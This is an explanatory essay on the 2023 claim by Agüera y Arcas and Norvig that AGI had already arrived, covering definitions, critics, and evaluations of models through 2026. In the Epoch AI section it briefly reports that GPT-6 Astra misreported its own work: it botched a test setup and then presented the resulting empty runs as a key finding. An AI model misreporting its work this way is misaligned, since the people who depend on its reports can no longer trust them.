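# "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here": the 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig

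## The essay, its authors and what "AGI" meant in 2023

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, was published in Noema, an American magazine of ideas, on October 10, 2023. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can handle a wide range of cognitive tasks, though people disagree about how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the large language models of that year, including those behind ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude, had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that these "frontier models" invented citations, repeated biases in their training data and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. But they expected that decades later people would consider these models the first true AGI, much as people now consider the ENIAC of 1945 the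 first general-purpose electronic computer.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have both spent much of their careers at Google. Agüera y Arcas moved there in 2013 from Microsoft, where he had been the architect of Bing Maps, according to Closer to Truth's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas*. Google Research's *Blaise Aguera y Arcas* page credits him with inventing federated learning, a way to train a model across many devices without sharing the private data on them. He is now a vice president and fellow at Google, chief technology officer of its Technology & Society group, and founder of Paradigms of Intelligence, a team that does basic research on neural computing, evolution and artificial life.

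Norvig is best known for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Stuart Russell. The first edition came out in 1995 and the fourth in 2020, and about 1,500 universities use it, according to Stanford HAI's *Peter Norvig* (2021). He headed the computational sciences division at NASA's Ames Research Center before joining Google in 2001. At Google he ran the work on core search algorithms, then research, and built the teams for machine translation, speech recognition and computer vision. In the autumn of 2021 he became a Distinguished Education Fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and Noema listed only that position beneath the essay.

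Norvig had not left Google, though. His résumé lists him as director of research from 2001 to the present, and his homepage, *Peter Norvig*, which includes work from 2025, still calls him "Research Director at Google". Info-Tech Research Group's *AGI Is Here*, a podcast interview from about 2025, introduces him as a researcher there and a former research director. Both men therefore have links to Google, which made Bard, although the byline appears to pair one author from industry with one from a university.

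### Narrow AI and the term invented against it

For most of the field's history, working AI systems were "narrow", meaning that each did one job. MYCIN, which Ted Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. SYSTRAN translated between languages. IBM's Deep Blue played chess well enough to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

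Later systems learned more from data and relied less on hand-written rules, but they too had fixed tasks. AlexNet sorted photographs into categories, and AlphaGo played the board game Go. The usual method was supervised learning, though AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself. In supervised learning, engineers collect a large set of examples, label each with the right answer, and adjust a neural network until its answers match the labels. Preparing the examples is much of the work, and a new task needs a new set. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider even a network that learns fifty tasks at once narrow, because engineers chose those tasks. In their view, a system stops being narrow when it is competent at tasks its designers never had in mind.

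Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on future warfare. The paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, described AGI and molecular nanotechnology as developments that went far beyond the Pentagon's plans. The term began to spread separately some years later, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book he was editing and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested it. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he didn't love the term but came to think it better than the alternatives, and that he learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards.

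The term "AGI" caught on because some researchers in the late 1990s and early 2000s thought that their colleagues, busy with projects like Deep Blue, had lost sight of the field's original goal of building a broadly capable machine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives this account in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, a 2024 Scientific American survey of the term. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time, although some of the "narrow" projects, including game playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

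The ambition these researchers wanted to revive had once included physical skills. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. But robots kept failing at tasks such as doing laundry and turning doorknobs, and according to Mitchell, the common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks. The term came to cover only cognitive tasks, and then roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's thesis depends on that change. They concede that manual labour remained a major challenge for the most sophisticated AI of 2023, so their thesis would have been false under Minsky's description, which included greasing a car.

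### Definitions that give different answers

People in 2023 used "AGI" to mean several things, even when they didn't require it to have a physical body, and the same chatbot could meet one definition but not another.

The most permissive sense stays close to the old contrast with narrow AI and is about breadth, meaning whether a system can take on a wide variety of tasks, including ones nobody prepared it for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use the term in this sense. Norvig later told Info-Tech Research Group that they were taking the "G" seriously. In his view, the field moved around 2022 from writing programs for Go or for recognising images to writing programs that can do things their inventors never thought of. The performance has to be competent but can be far from perfect.

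Shane Legg, who suggested the term to Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, defines AGI as a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. This is stricter than it sounds, because if the machine keeps failing at an ordinary mental task that most adults can manage, that failure counts against it however many other things it does well. The models of 2023 had gaps of this kind, such as inventing citations and getting sums wrong. Legg did not think AGI had arrived. In the same month as the essay, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 50% chance it would come by 2028. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, IBM's explanation of the term (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), sets an even stricter human standard, requiring a system to match or exceed human abilities "across any task". The version updated in July 2026 still describes AGI as hypothetical.

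A third standard, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must do better than people, not just match them, and must work largely on its own instead of only answering well when asked. Nothing in 2023 came near this standard. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that frontier models were not qualified to be lawyers or doctors, even though they could pass the examinations. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object that OpenAI's definition reduces scientific, engineering and social questions to an economic measure.

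The dispute over the essay is partly about the meaning of "AGI" and partly about facts. Someone who accepts the breadth definition can still doubt that the models of 2023 were competent at tasks new to them.

In a preprint later in 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to avoid defining AGI by a single threshold. They proposed six levels of performance ("No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman") and recorded separately whether a system was narrow or general. They classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", meaning that it was general and equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of nonphysical tasks. This is close in substance to what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had said, though the label is more modest. But Scientific American points out that Morris and her colleagues did not specify which tasks to test or how many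 a system must handle to count as general.

"General" is no easier to define than "AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight senses in which machine-learning researchers use the idea. A system may be general because it handles many tasks, because it accepts many kinds of data, or because it does well on material absent from its training, and it can be general in one of these senses but not another. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, some of which conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan poorly for the long term.

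Norvig and Agüera y Arcas have not been attached to the term. Norvig told Info-Tech Research Group that he doesn't really like it and that it has no clear definition. Agüera y Arcas has since co-written an essay, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), in which AGI seems to lie ahead. According to the summary published with it, AGI "may arrive" through societies of AI agents whose combined capacities exceed those of any one model. That wording is odd if AGI arrived in 2023, unless the term now means something larger.

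### How a language model learns, and what it learns from a prompt

The case for breadth rests on how large language models acquire their abilities, which is quite unlike the way engineers built the narrow systems. A language model, in the definition Norvig gave in the same interview, is a probability distribution over the next words given the words so far:

P(next word | previous words)

Training starts with a neural network that knows next to nothing and a very large body of text; for the frontier models of 2023 the essay's figure is hundreds of gigabytes. Suppose the text contains the sentence "The chair is red." The network receives "The chair is" and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Say it gives "red" a probability of 0.02. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that number, which is about 3.9. It then shifts each of the network's parameters,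 the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, very slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Had "red" received a probability of 0.5, the penalty would have been about 0.7. Then comes the next word, and the next passage, an enormous number of times. (In practice the units are tokens, which are often fragments of words.)

Nobody has to label the training text, because the next word is always the answer, and nobody chooses the tasks. A model predicts the next word of a French translation better if it has some grasp of French, and the last line of a worked sum better if it can do some arithmetic, so this one objective rewards many skills that no engineer listed. The field, including Norvig, was surprised that training a nearly blank network on billions of words worked so well. When he began graduate work on language in 1980, he and his colleagues thought they understood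 syntax and the meanings of words, and expected the hard part to be whatever goes on in the head.

After this stage, a network can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. The makers of ChatGPT and similar chatbots therefore trained their networks further, on sample answers written by people and on people's ratings of the networks' replies. The chatbots of 2023 wrote their answers one word at a time, which reminded Norvig of a politician who talks without pausing to think. He said newer models can try several approaches, then criticise and compare them before responding.

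All of this changes the parameters, whereas in-context learning leaves them unchanged and the model picks up a new task from the prompt alone. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig illustrate it with a made-up word, "equiantonyms", which they define as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. They then ask for some examples. To answer, a model has to apply both parts of the definition it has just read. "Fast" and "slow" qualify, as do "wet" and "dry", but "hot" and "cold" don't because they differ in length. This is called "zero-shot" learning because the prompt describes the task without giving any examples.

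In the "few-shot" version, the user gives examples of the task instead of describing it. The prompt might pair "fast" with "slow" and "rich" with "poor", then give "old" and leave its partner blank. Both "young" and "new" are opposites of "old", but only "new" has the same number of letters, as the words in the earlier pairs do. A model that answers "new" for that reason has inferred a rule that the user never stated. Its parameters don't change, so what it learned doesn't carry over to a new conversation without the definition or the examples.

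Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider this ability more important than any particular task models can do, because it extends the range of tasks from those in the training text to any that a user can describe. Their "equiantonyms" example is less convincing than the principle. It combines two familiar tasks, finding opposites and counting letters, so one can doubt how new it is. The word has also been on the web since October 2023, so later models may have been trained on it. For those that were, the question no longer tests learning from the prompt alone.

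### The autumn of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, a little more than ten months before the essay appeared, and followed it in March 2023 with GPT-4, a considerably stronger model. That same month, Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, posted a paper called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Before GPT-4's release, they had tested an early version on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology. In the best-known test, they had it draw a unicorn by writing code in a graphics language. They concluded that the model could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete version of an AGI system, but noted that it planned ahead poorly. Outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version because OpenAI had not made it public.

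Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further than the Microsoft group. Bubeck and his colleagues had made a guarded claim about one model after experimenting with it for months. The Noema essay extends the claim to a whole generation of models, including LLaMA and Bard, without presenting new experiments. It relies mainly on the argument that generality is the threshold that matters.

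## The claim that models are already general, and whether that is enough

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did not set out their case as a formal argument, but its steps are easy to separate:

1. A narrow system performs only the tasks that its engineers chose and trained it for.
2. The frontier models of 2023 were general in five ways: in topics, tasks, modalities (kinds of input and output, such as text, images and sound), languages and "instructability".
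3. Instructability, or in-context learning, matters most, because it opens the range to any task that a user can describe.
4. A machine that makes this kind of step counts as general even if it is slow and unreliable, as the ENIAC was.
5. The frontier models of 2023 were therefore AGI, and their successors will improve on them as later computers improved on the ENIAC.

The evidence for the five kinds of generality is uneven. The models could discuss any topic people had written about online. They could also translate between languages even when the training data contained no example translations between them, which is a good example of an ability that no engineer supplied. The claim about modalities is weaker. Some 2023 systems processed audio or video and some were connected to robots, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claim only that frontier models can "in principle" handle every known sense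 and movement.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also limited their claim. They wrote that frontier models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that meets three conditions: people are able to do it, both the question and the answer can be put into ordinary language, and there is some way to measure how well it was done. These conditions exclude problems nobody has solved, physical work, and tasks nobody knows how to score, such as consoling a friend. Many other tasks meet all three conditions, including multiplying two five-digit numbers.

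### What the ENIAC comparison supports

Unlike the Differential Analyzer, an earlier machine for solving differential equations, the ENIAC could carry out instructions in sequence, repeat them in loops and choose between them according to a condition. This matters because Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single "universal" machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, if someone gives it a coded description of the other machine. Being universal does not depend on speed, though it does require enough memory. When one of the ENIAC's vacuum tubes failed, engineers could replace it and run the program again, so the fault did not change which programs the machine could express.

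A language model is general in a different sense. It answers any task described to it with some probability of being right, which varies from task to task. If a model gets each step of a calculation right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a twenty-step calculation correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Unlike a slow computer, which eventually reaches the right answer, an unreliable model may never reach it. Even a program that returned random words could "attempt" any task, so breadth means little without a standard for how good the answers must be.

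*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) formalizes this point by measuring a system's success as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, roughly a list of tasks weighted by how often each comes up. Good results on the prompts people actually send are evidence of competence on that distribution, but not on every other one. No person would pass a test over every possible distribution either, so this is a stronger objection to "any task" than to "general".

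The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, doubts that Turing would have applied universality to intelligence. A universal machine usually runs another machine's program much more slowly than that machine does. If intelligence includes responding quickly enough, the universal machine could compute everything the other machine does and still be less intelligent.

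The comparison with the ENIAC works better as a claim about history. People remember the ENIAC as a first because later computers kept its main idea and improved everything else. Later language models have likewise kept the ability to take on a task from a description, so historians may well come to treat the models of 2023 in the same way. But that judgement would be about what later models inherited from them, and would not show that the 2023 models performed competently at nearly everything.

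### A scorecard and a threshold

The essay's account of generality contains a tension. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig want readers to think of general intelligence as a "multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition". But they also see a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general systems, and their title is a yes to what looks like a yes/no question.

The discontinuity and the scorecard are compatible, because the first concerns whether engineers or users set a system's tasks, while the second measures the range and quality of its abilities. On this reading, "already here" means that the models had become general rather than narrow, which is true but leaves mostly open how well they performed. However, all five of the essay's headings are kinds of breadth, and none covers reliability, where the models of 2023 were weakest.

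### The objections of 2023

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied the following week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). They wrote that language models could not dependably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess, reason about family relationships, make plans, or write a biography without inventing facts. Marcus's nine-year-old was better at the multiplication. The training text presumably explains how to multiply and play chess many times over, yet the models failed to apply those rules dependably.

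Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted the arithmetic mistakes, and every person does some things badly too. Most adults would make errors multiplying five-digit numbers in their heads. This is a fair defence of the claim that the models were broadly capable, but not of the claim that they could do "pretty much any information task", because multiplication and making legal chess moves meet all three of the essay's conditions for such a task.

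Marcus and Davis also attacked the statement that the "most important parts" of AGI already existed. They argued that nobody can know which parts matter most before somebody has built the whole, and they suspected that several large discoveries were still missing. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could reply that they were defining what separates general AI from narrow AI, not predicting how to build some future machine. But the models of 2023 did lack something, and anyone who means more by AGI than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do still needs to know what it was. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, dates a new period of model development from September 2024, when developers began to have models spend more computation on reasoning before they answer.

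Their comparison with the World Wide Web is less successful, because the web can't be instructed the way a language model can. They pointed out that the web began as a way to share scientific papers and now supports shops and much else, yet nobody calls it AGI. But programmers had to build each of those shops, whereas a user can give a language model a new job in one sentence. The example does weaken the ENIAC comparison, because a general-purpose computer is general too, and nobody thinks this alone made the ENIAC intelligent.

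Shane Legg disagreed with the essay about the standard for AGI. When Marcus and Davis asked him on X whether he accepted the argument, he replied politely and, by their account, confirmed that his Google colleagues had lowered the standard. They also report that Melanie Mitchell was at least as annoyed as they were by the essay's condescension. It is hard to tell from the essay whether the models meet even the lower standard, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig require competence at tasks the designers never envisioned but don't say what score would count as competent.

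### Separating breadth from performance

Legg made his disagreement more exact later that year in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that rated ChatGPT "emerging AGI". He and his co-authors agreed with the essay that generality is crucial but held that it must come with a measure of performance. If a model can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct, they wrote, its generality is "not yet sufficiently performant". On their scale, a general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few does not raise it.

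| Level | Performance required on most tasks | General systems at that level in 2023 | Definition of AGI that fits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini | The Noema essay's |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None | Legg's |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None | |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | None | OpenAI's charter |
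| Superhuman | Better than every person | None | |

Legg and the essay were thus one level apart. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the "competent" level but were only "emerging" at most things, including mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues therefore rated language models "Emerging AGI" overall and listed them as "competent" narrow AI only for a subset of tasks. Later writers have misreported this rating. Krakauer, for example, writes that the paper classed current systems as "Competent" narrow AI and not as any level of AGI.

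Morris and colleagues offered no test to go with these levels. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Yoshua Bengio and others, provides one. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides that into ten cognitive domains taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a standard psychological account of human abilities. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored highest of the systems tested, at 57%. GPT-5 was much stronger than any model the essay discussed, but still fell far short of this standard.

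A single percentage is informative only if a model's abilities tend to rise together. Krakauer tested this on 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. One common factor accounted for 90% of the variation, which means that a model good at one test was usually good at the others. Among the reasoning models that came after September 2024, the figure was 64%, on a slightly smaller set of benchmarks. He had only four such models, so this is at best a hint that abilities were becoming less even.

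François Chollet, who created the ARC series of tests, thinks that scores of this kind measure the wrong thing. In his view, a benchmark score shows skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data, while intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In-context learning is the closest the essay comes to evidence of this efficiency, since a model that learns a task from one sentence has learned it with very little experience. But the essay reports only that the models could do it, and Chollet would want to know how much experience they needed compared with a person.

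### The same dispute over stronger models

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego defended the essay's conclusion in Nature. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, with depth within each domain as well as breadth across domains. This is close to Legg's definition and stricter than the one Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used. Johnson, summarising the article for the university, describes three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation at the lowest, gold-medal olympiad performance and PhD-level problem solving in the middle, and revolutionary discoveries at the highest. Chen and colleagues hold that current models meet the lower two tiers and that few humans meet the third. To the objection that models invent facts, they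 reply that people have false memories too, and nobody takes that to show that people lack general intelligence.

Marcus replied again in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. They argued that benchmark results are poor evidence of general intelligence because developers train models on the tests or on very similar material. They cited a comparison in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. The three also discounted the open mathematical problems that models had solved, arguing that some had stayed open because they were obscure and that the solutions mostly recombined known techniques.

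In 2023 the argument was about whether breadth was enough for general intelligence. By 2026 both sides wanted breadth and good performance, but they disagreed about what good performance proves. Chen and colleagues make a fair point that critics often ask more of machines than of people. But the news-source study shows why a model giving the same answer as a person may be weak evidence. A person who knows when to be unsure will do better on an unfamiliar case than a model that happened to reach the same verdict on an earlier one. Settling the disagreement requires tasks that a model cannot have practised.

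### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of such tasks. A player enters an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished that level.

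OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the test in two set-ups, described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model carries only its own written notes from one request to the next. It scored 99.9% in the other, where the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. In that second set-up, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

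The second score seems the fairer comparison with people, who do not lose their train of thought between moves, but ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up. The 37-point gap also shows that some of a model's apparent generality depends on the software around it. The result answers much of Chollet's worry about bought skill, but the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation and does not claim that it is AGI.

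Agüera y Arcas and Norvig explained what they meant by "general", but some later claims that AGI had arrived were less careful. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He mentioned in the same post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and The Next Web (2026) noted that he was replying to the head of the firm that built OpenAI's campus in Texas. Marcus objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

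A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which brings together researchers in the field, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For Turing's imitation game, the society relied on results from earlier GPT models. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. For example, OpenAI said its proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model stronger than Astra, and that Astra formalised and verified it.

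The comparison includes ten tasks that Marcus chose with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to develop the Hendrycks definition and then turning to these tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. It is fair to criticize the tasks' difficulty, but Marcus had proposed a similar list in 2022, so he did not devise the method to exclude Astra. The earlier list included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Astra's work on Navier–Stokes was close to the last of these.

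### The failures of 2023, three years on

Planning has improved most clearly among the weaknesses that Marcus and Davis listed. Astra wrote itself ordered sequences of moves in ARC-AGI-3, using a shorthand it had devised for each game's rules. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went in six months from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

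The evidence on multiplication and the rules of chess is indirect, because nobody seems to have published a 2026 repeat of those tests. A model that can write and run a program can multiply exactly, and Astra built its own search programs and game models when ARC Prize's testers let it run code. Whether a network can multiply reliably without running code is a separate question, which matters less in practice than it did in 2023.

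Models now invent facts less often, but they still make errors of judgement. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. The model read the code of the two apps that controlled the keyboard and wrote six working games at the first attempt. This is a far better example of an unforeseen task than the essay's "equiantonyms". Mollick also had the model rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and confidently interpreted poems without considering what Auden had said about them, and the model did not notice these problems itself. Mollick calls the result "Jagged AGI", meaning AI that is nearly as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on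 a computer, but with gaps that are no longer mainly simple mistakes.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found similar gaps when it gave models its own staff's work. In October 2026 it set six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, in which Epoch gave six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, real tasks from its own work.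 None met the employee standard on any task.

This is strong evidence that current models cannot replace skilled staff unsupervised, and so are not AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. It is weaker evidence against their generality, because most adults would also fall short of what Epoch expects of its researchers and designers. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Before publishing the October results, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

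## The essay's four explanations for why others disagree

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig spent most of their essay on the people who disagreed with them. They gave four reasons for the "reluctance to acknowledge AGI": a healthy scepticism about metrics, an ideological commitment to other theories of AI, a devotion to human or biological exceptionalism, and a concern about the economic implications.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went through the essay two weeks later in a podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023). Bender objected that asking why people are reluctant to acknowledge AGI assumes that AGI exists. She pointed out that the four reasons don't include the possibility that the claim is false.

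### Exams and fluent speech

A law exam samples only a few topics, but a person who passes it can usually handle related questions too, because these abilities tend to go together in people. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig pointed out that we can't safely infer the same about a model whose developers have tuned its training to the exam's types of question. They cited Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

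*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) extends the point to tests for which nobody has coached the model. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. But if skill at such puzzles is linked to wider abilities, researchers have seen that link only in humans.

Fluent speech can mislead people in a similar way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call this the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after the hero of *Being There*, whom people take seriously only because he looks like someone they should take seriously. Joseph Weizenbaum saw the effect in the 1960s with a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, the program might ask what else came to mind about their father. It was only about 200 lines long, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could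 talk to it privately, as the philosopher Ned Block recounts in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

Bender agreed that fluency is not intelligence but thought that fluency had fooled Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves. In her view, a model is always continuing a string of text, whether the task is answering questions, summarising or telling stories, and readers interpret the output as an answer. This explains well how a vague paragraph can seem wise. It works less well for tasks with checkable results, such as programming, because whether a program runs doesn't depend on how a reader interprets it.

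Doubts about metrics are also a problem for the essay's own thesis, because if exam scores overstate what models can do, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig need other evidence that the models were competent at nearly every information task. They called for better tests and mentioned HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford. Bender replied that nobody can test a machine that is supposed to do everything, and that critics do not have to propose a test, because the burden of proof is on those making the extraordinary claim. She is right about the burden of proof, but examiners cannot test a person on everything either, and they still learn something from a sample of tasks.

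### Rival theories of intelligence

The "ideological commitment" was mainly to symbolic AI. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis holds that thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to rules, and that no system can be intelligent without this ability. A symbolic program might store "The chair is red" and infer that the chair is not blue. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig objected that words such as "red" and "chair" have no exact boundaries, and that few such inferences always hold, since a chair can be both red and blue. They wrote that decades of work on such programs had produced nothing resembling AGI.

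Agüera y Arcas and Norvig quoted two critics of language models. Noam Chomsky wrote that the models reason and use language in a profoundly different way from people, which gives them "ineradicable defects". Gary Marcus said the models learn to sound human but have no idea what they are saying. He allowed that neural networks might be part of an AGI, but thought a robust system would also need machinery for manipulating symbols.

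Bender complained that the essay had overlooked an argument she made with Alexander Koller in 2020. They had argued that a system whose only input is linguistic form, meaning the strings of words themselves, cannot learn what the words mean. The essay links to their paper but answers only the claim that a system needs explicit symbols, which they had not made. Agüera y Arcas addressed the question of meaning in a later book. According to the summary his interviewer gave in a 2026 conversation for MIT's Poggio Lab, the book describes language as a compressed version of people's models of the world, including what they perceive. A system trained on text would then receive sensory information in another form.

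Agüera y Arcas and Norvig replied to the symbolic critics that neural networks can do anything a computer can do. They wrote that a network can learn to approximate any computable function, to any accuracy, from examples of the function's inputs and outputs.

This resembles the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved in 1989. Let f be a continuous function on a closed, bounded region K, and let ε be any margin of error above zero. Then there is a network with one hidden layer of N units,

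g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N),

such that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K. Here σ is a fixed S-shaped curve, and the a's, w's and b's are the network's parameters.

The theorem proves that suitable parameters exist. It does not limit how large N may have to be, guarantee that training will find the parameters, or cover inputs outside K.

Finite data is another problem. Suppose a network is trained on three examples, in which 1 gives 1, 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 9. The function x² fits them all, but so does x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). For an input of 4, the two functions give 16 and 22. Some network can approximate each function, but the examples don't show which is correct. More examples would rule out the second function but leave infinitely many others that fit. A trained network's output for a new input therefore depends on its design, its data and the training method, none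 of which the theorem covers.

Agüera y Arcas's own experience shows that the theorem is little help in predicting which neural networks will be generally intelligent. He told the Poggio Lab that he had long known that neural networks are general function approximators, and had concluded that some arrangement of them would probably do what brains do. But in 2015, when his team was working on next-word prediction for a phone keyboard, he did not expect it to lead to general intelligence. He changed his mind in 2021 after talking to LaMDA, a Google chatbot that could explain why a joke was funny and write short working functions that were not in its training data.

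The theorem does count against the view that neural networks cannot be intelligent in principle, provided that intelligent behaviour is a function of the kind it covers. Experiments have to establish what training on text can achieve, and the evidence since 2023 has mostly favoured Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. GPT-6 Astra, for example, worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, which is hard to reconcile with the view that learned statistics cannot support reasoning. In 2025 Agüera y Arcas called the demand for explicit symbols "increasingly untenable". But Astra's shorthand notes and search programs involve explicit symbols, so Marcus was partly right about what a capable system would use, although engineers did not have to build the symbols in.

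Marcus has also treated particular failures as signs of a fundamental flaw. In 2018 he pointed to images with changes too small for people to notice, which made image-recognition networks give the wrong label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that experiments found that the networks responded consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. They add that people fall for optical illusions, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. On this view, a single strange error or excellent score is weak evidence about a system's overall ability.

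### Whether a good enough test settles the matter

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig sort objections into two kinds. A prescriptive criticism is that a system must be built in a certain way to count as AGI, however well it performs. An empirical criticism is that a given method will not produce the needed performance. They think passing a well-constructed test refutes an empirical criticism. They reject prescriptive criticism altogether because they think the test should be sufficient, and that people should improve it if it isn't.

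Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) offer some support for this in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They note that whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results is an open factual question, and that it is bad practice to settle such questions by definition.

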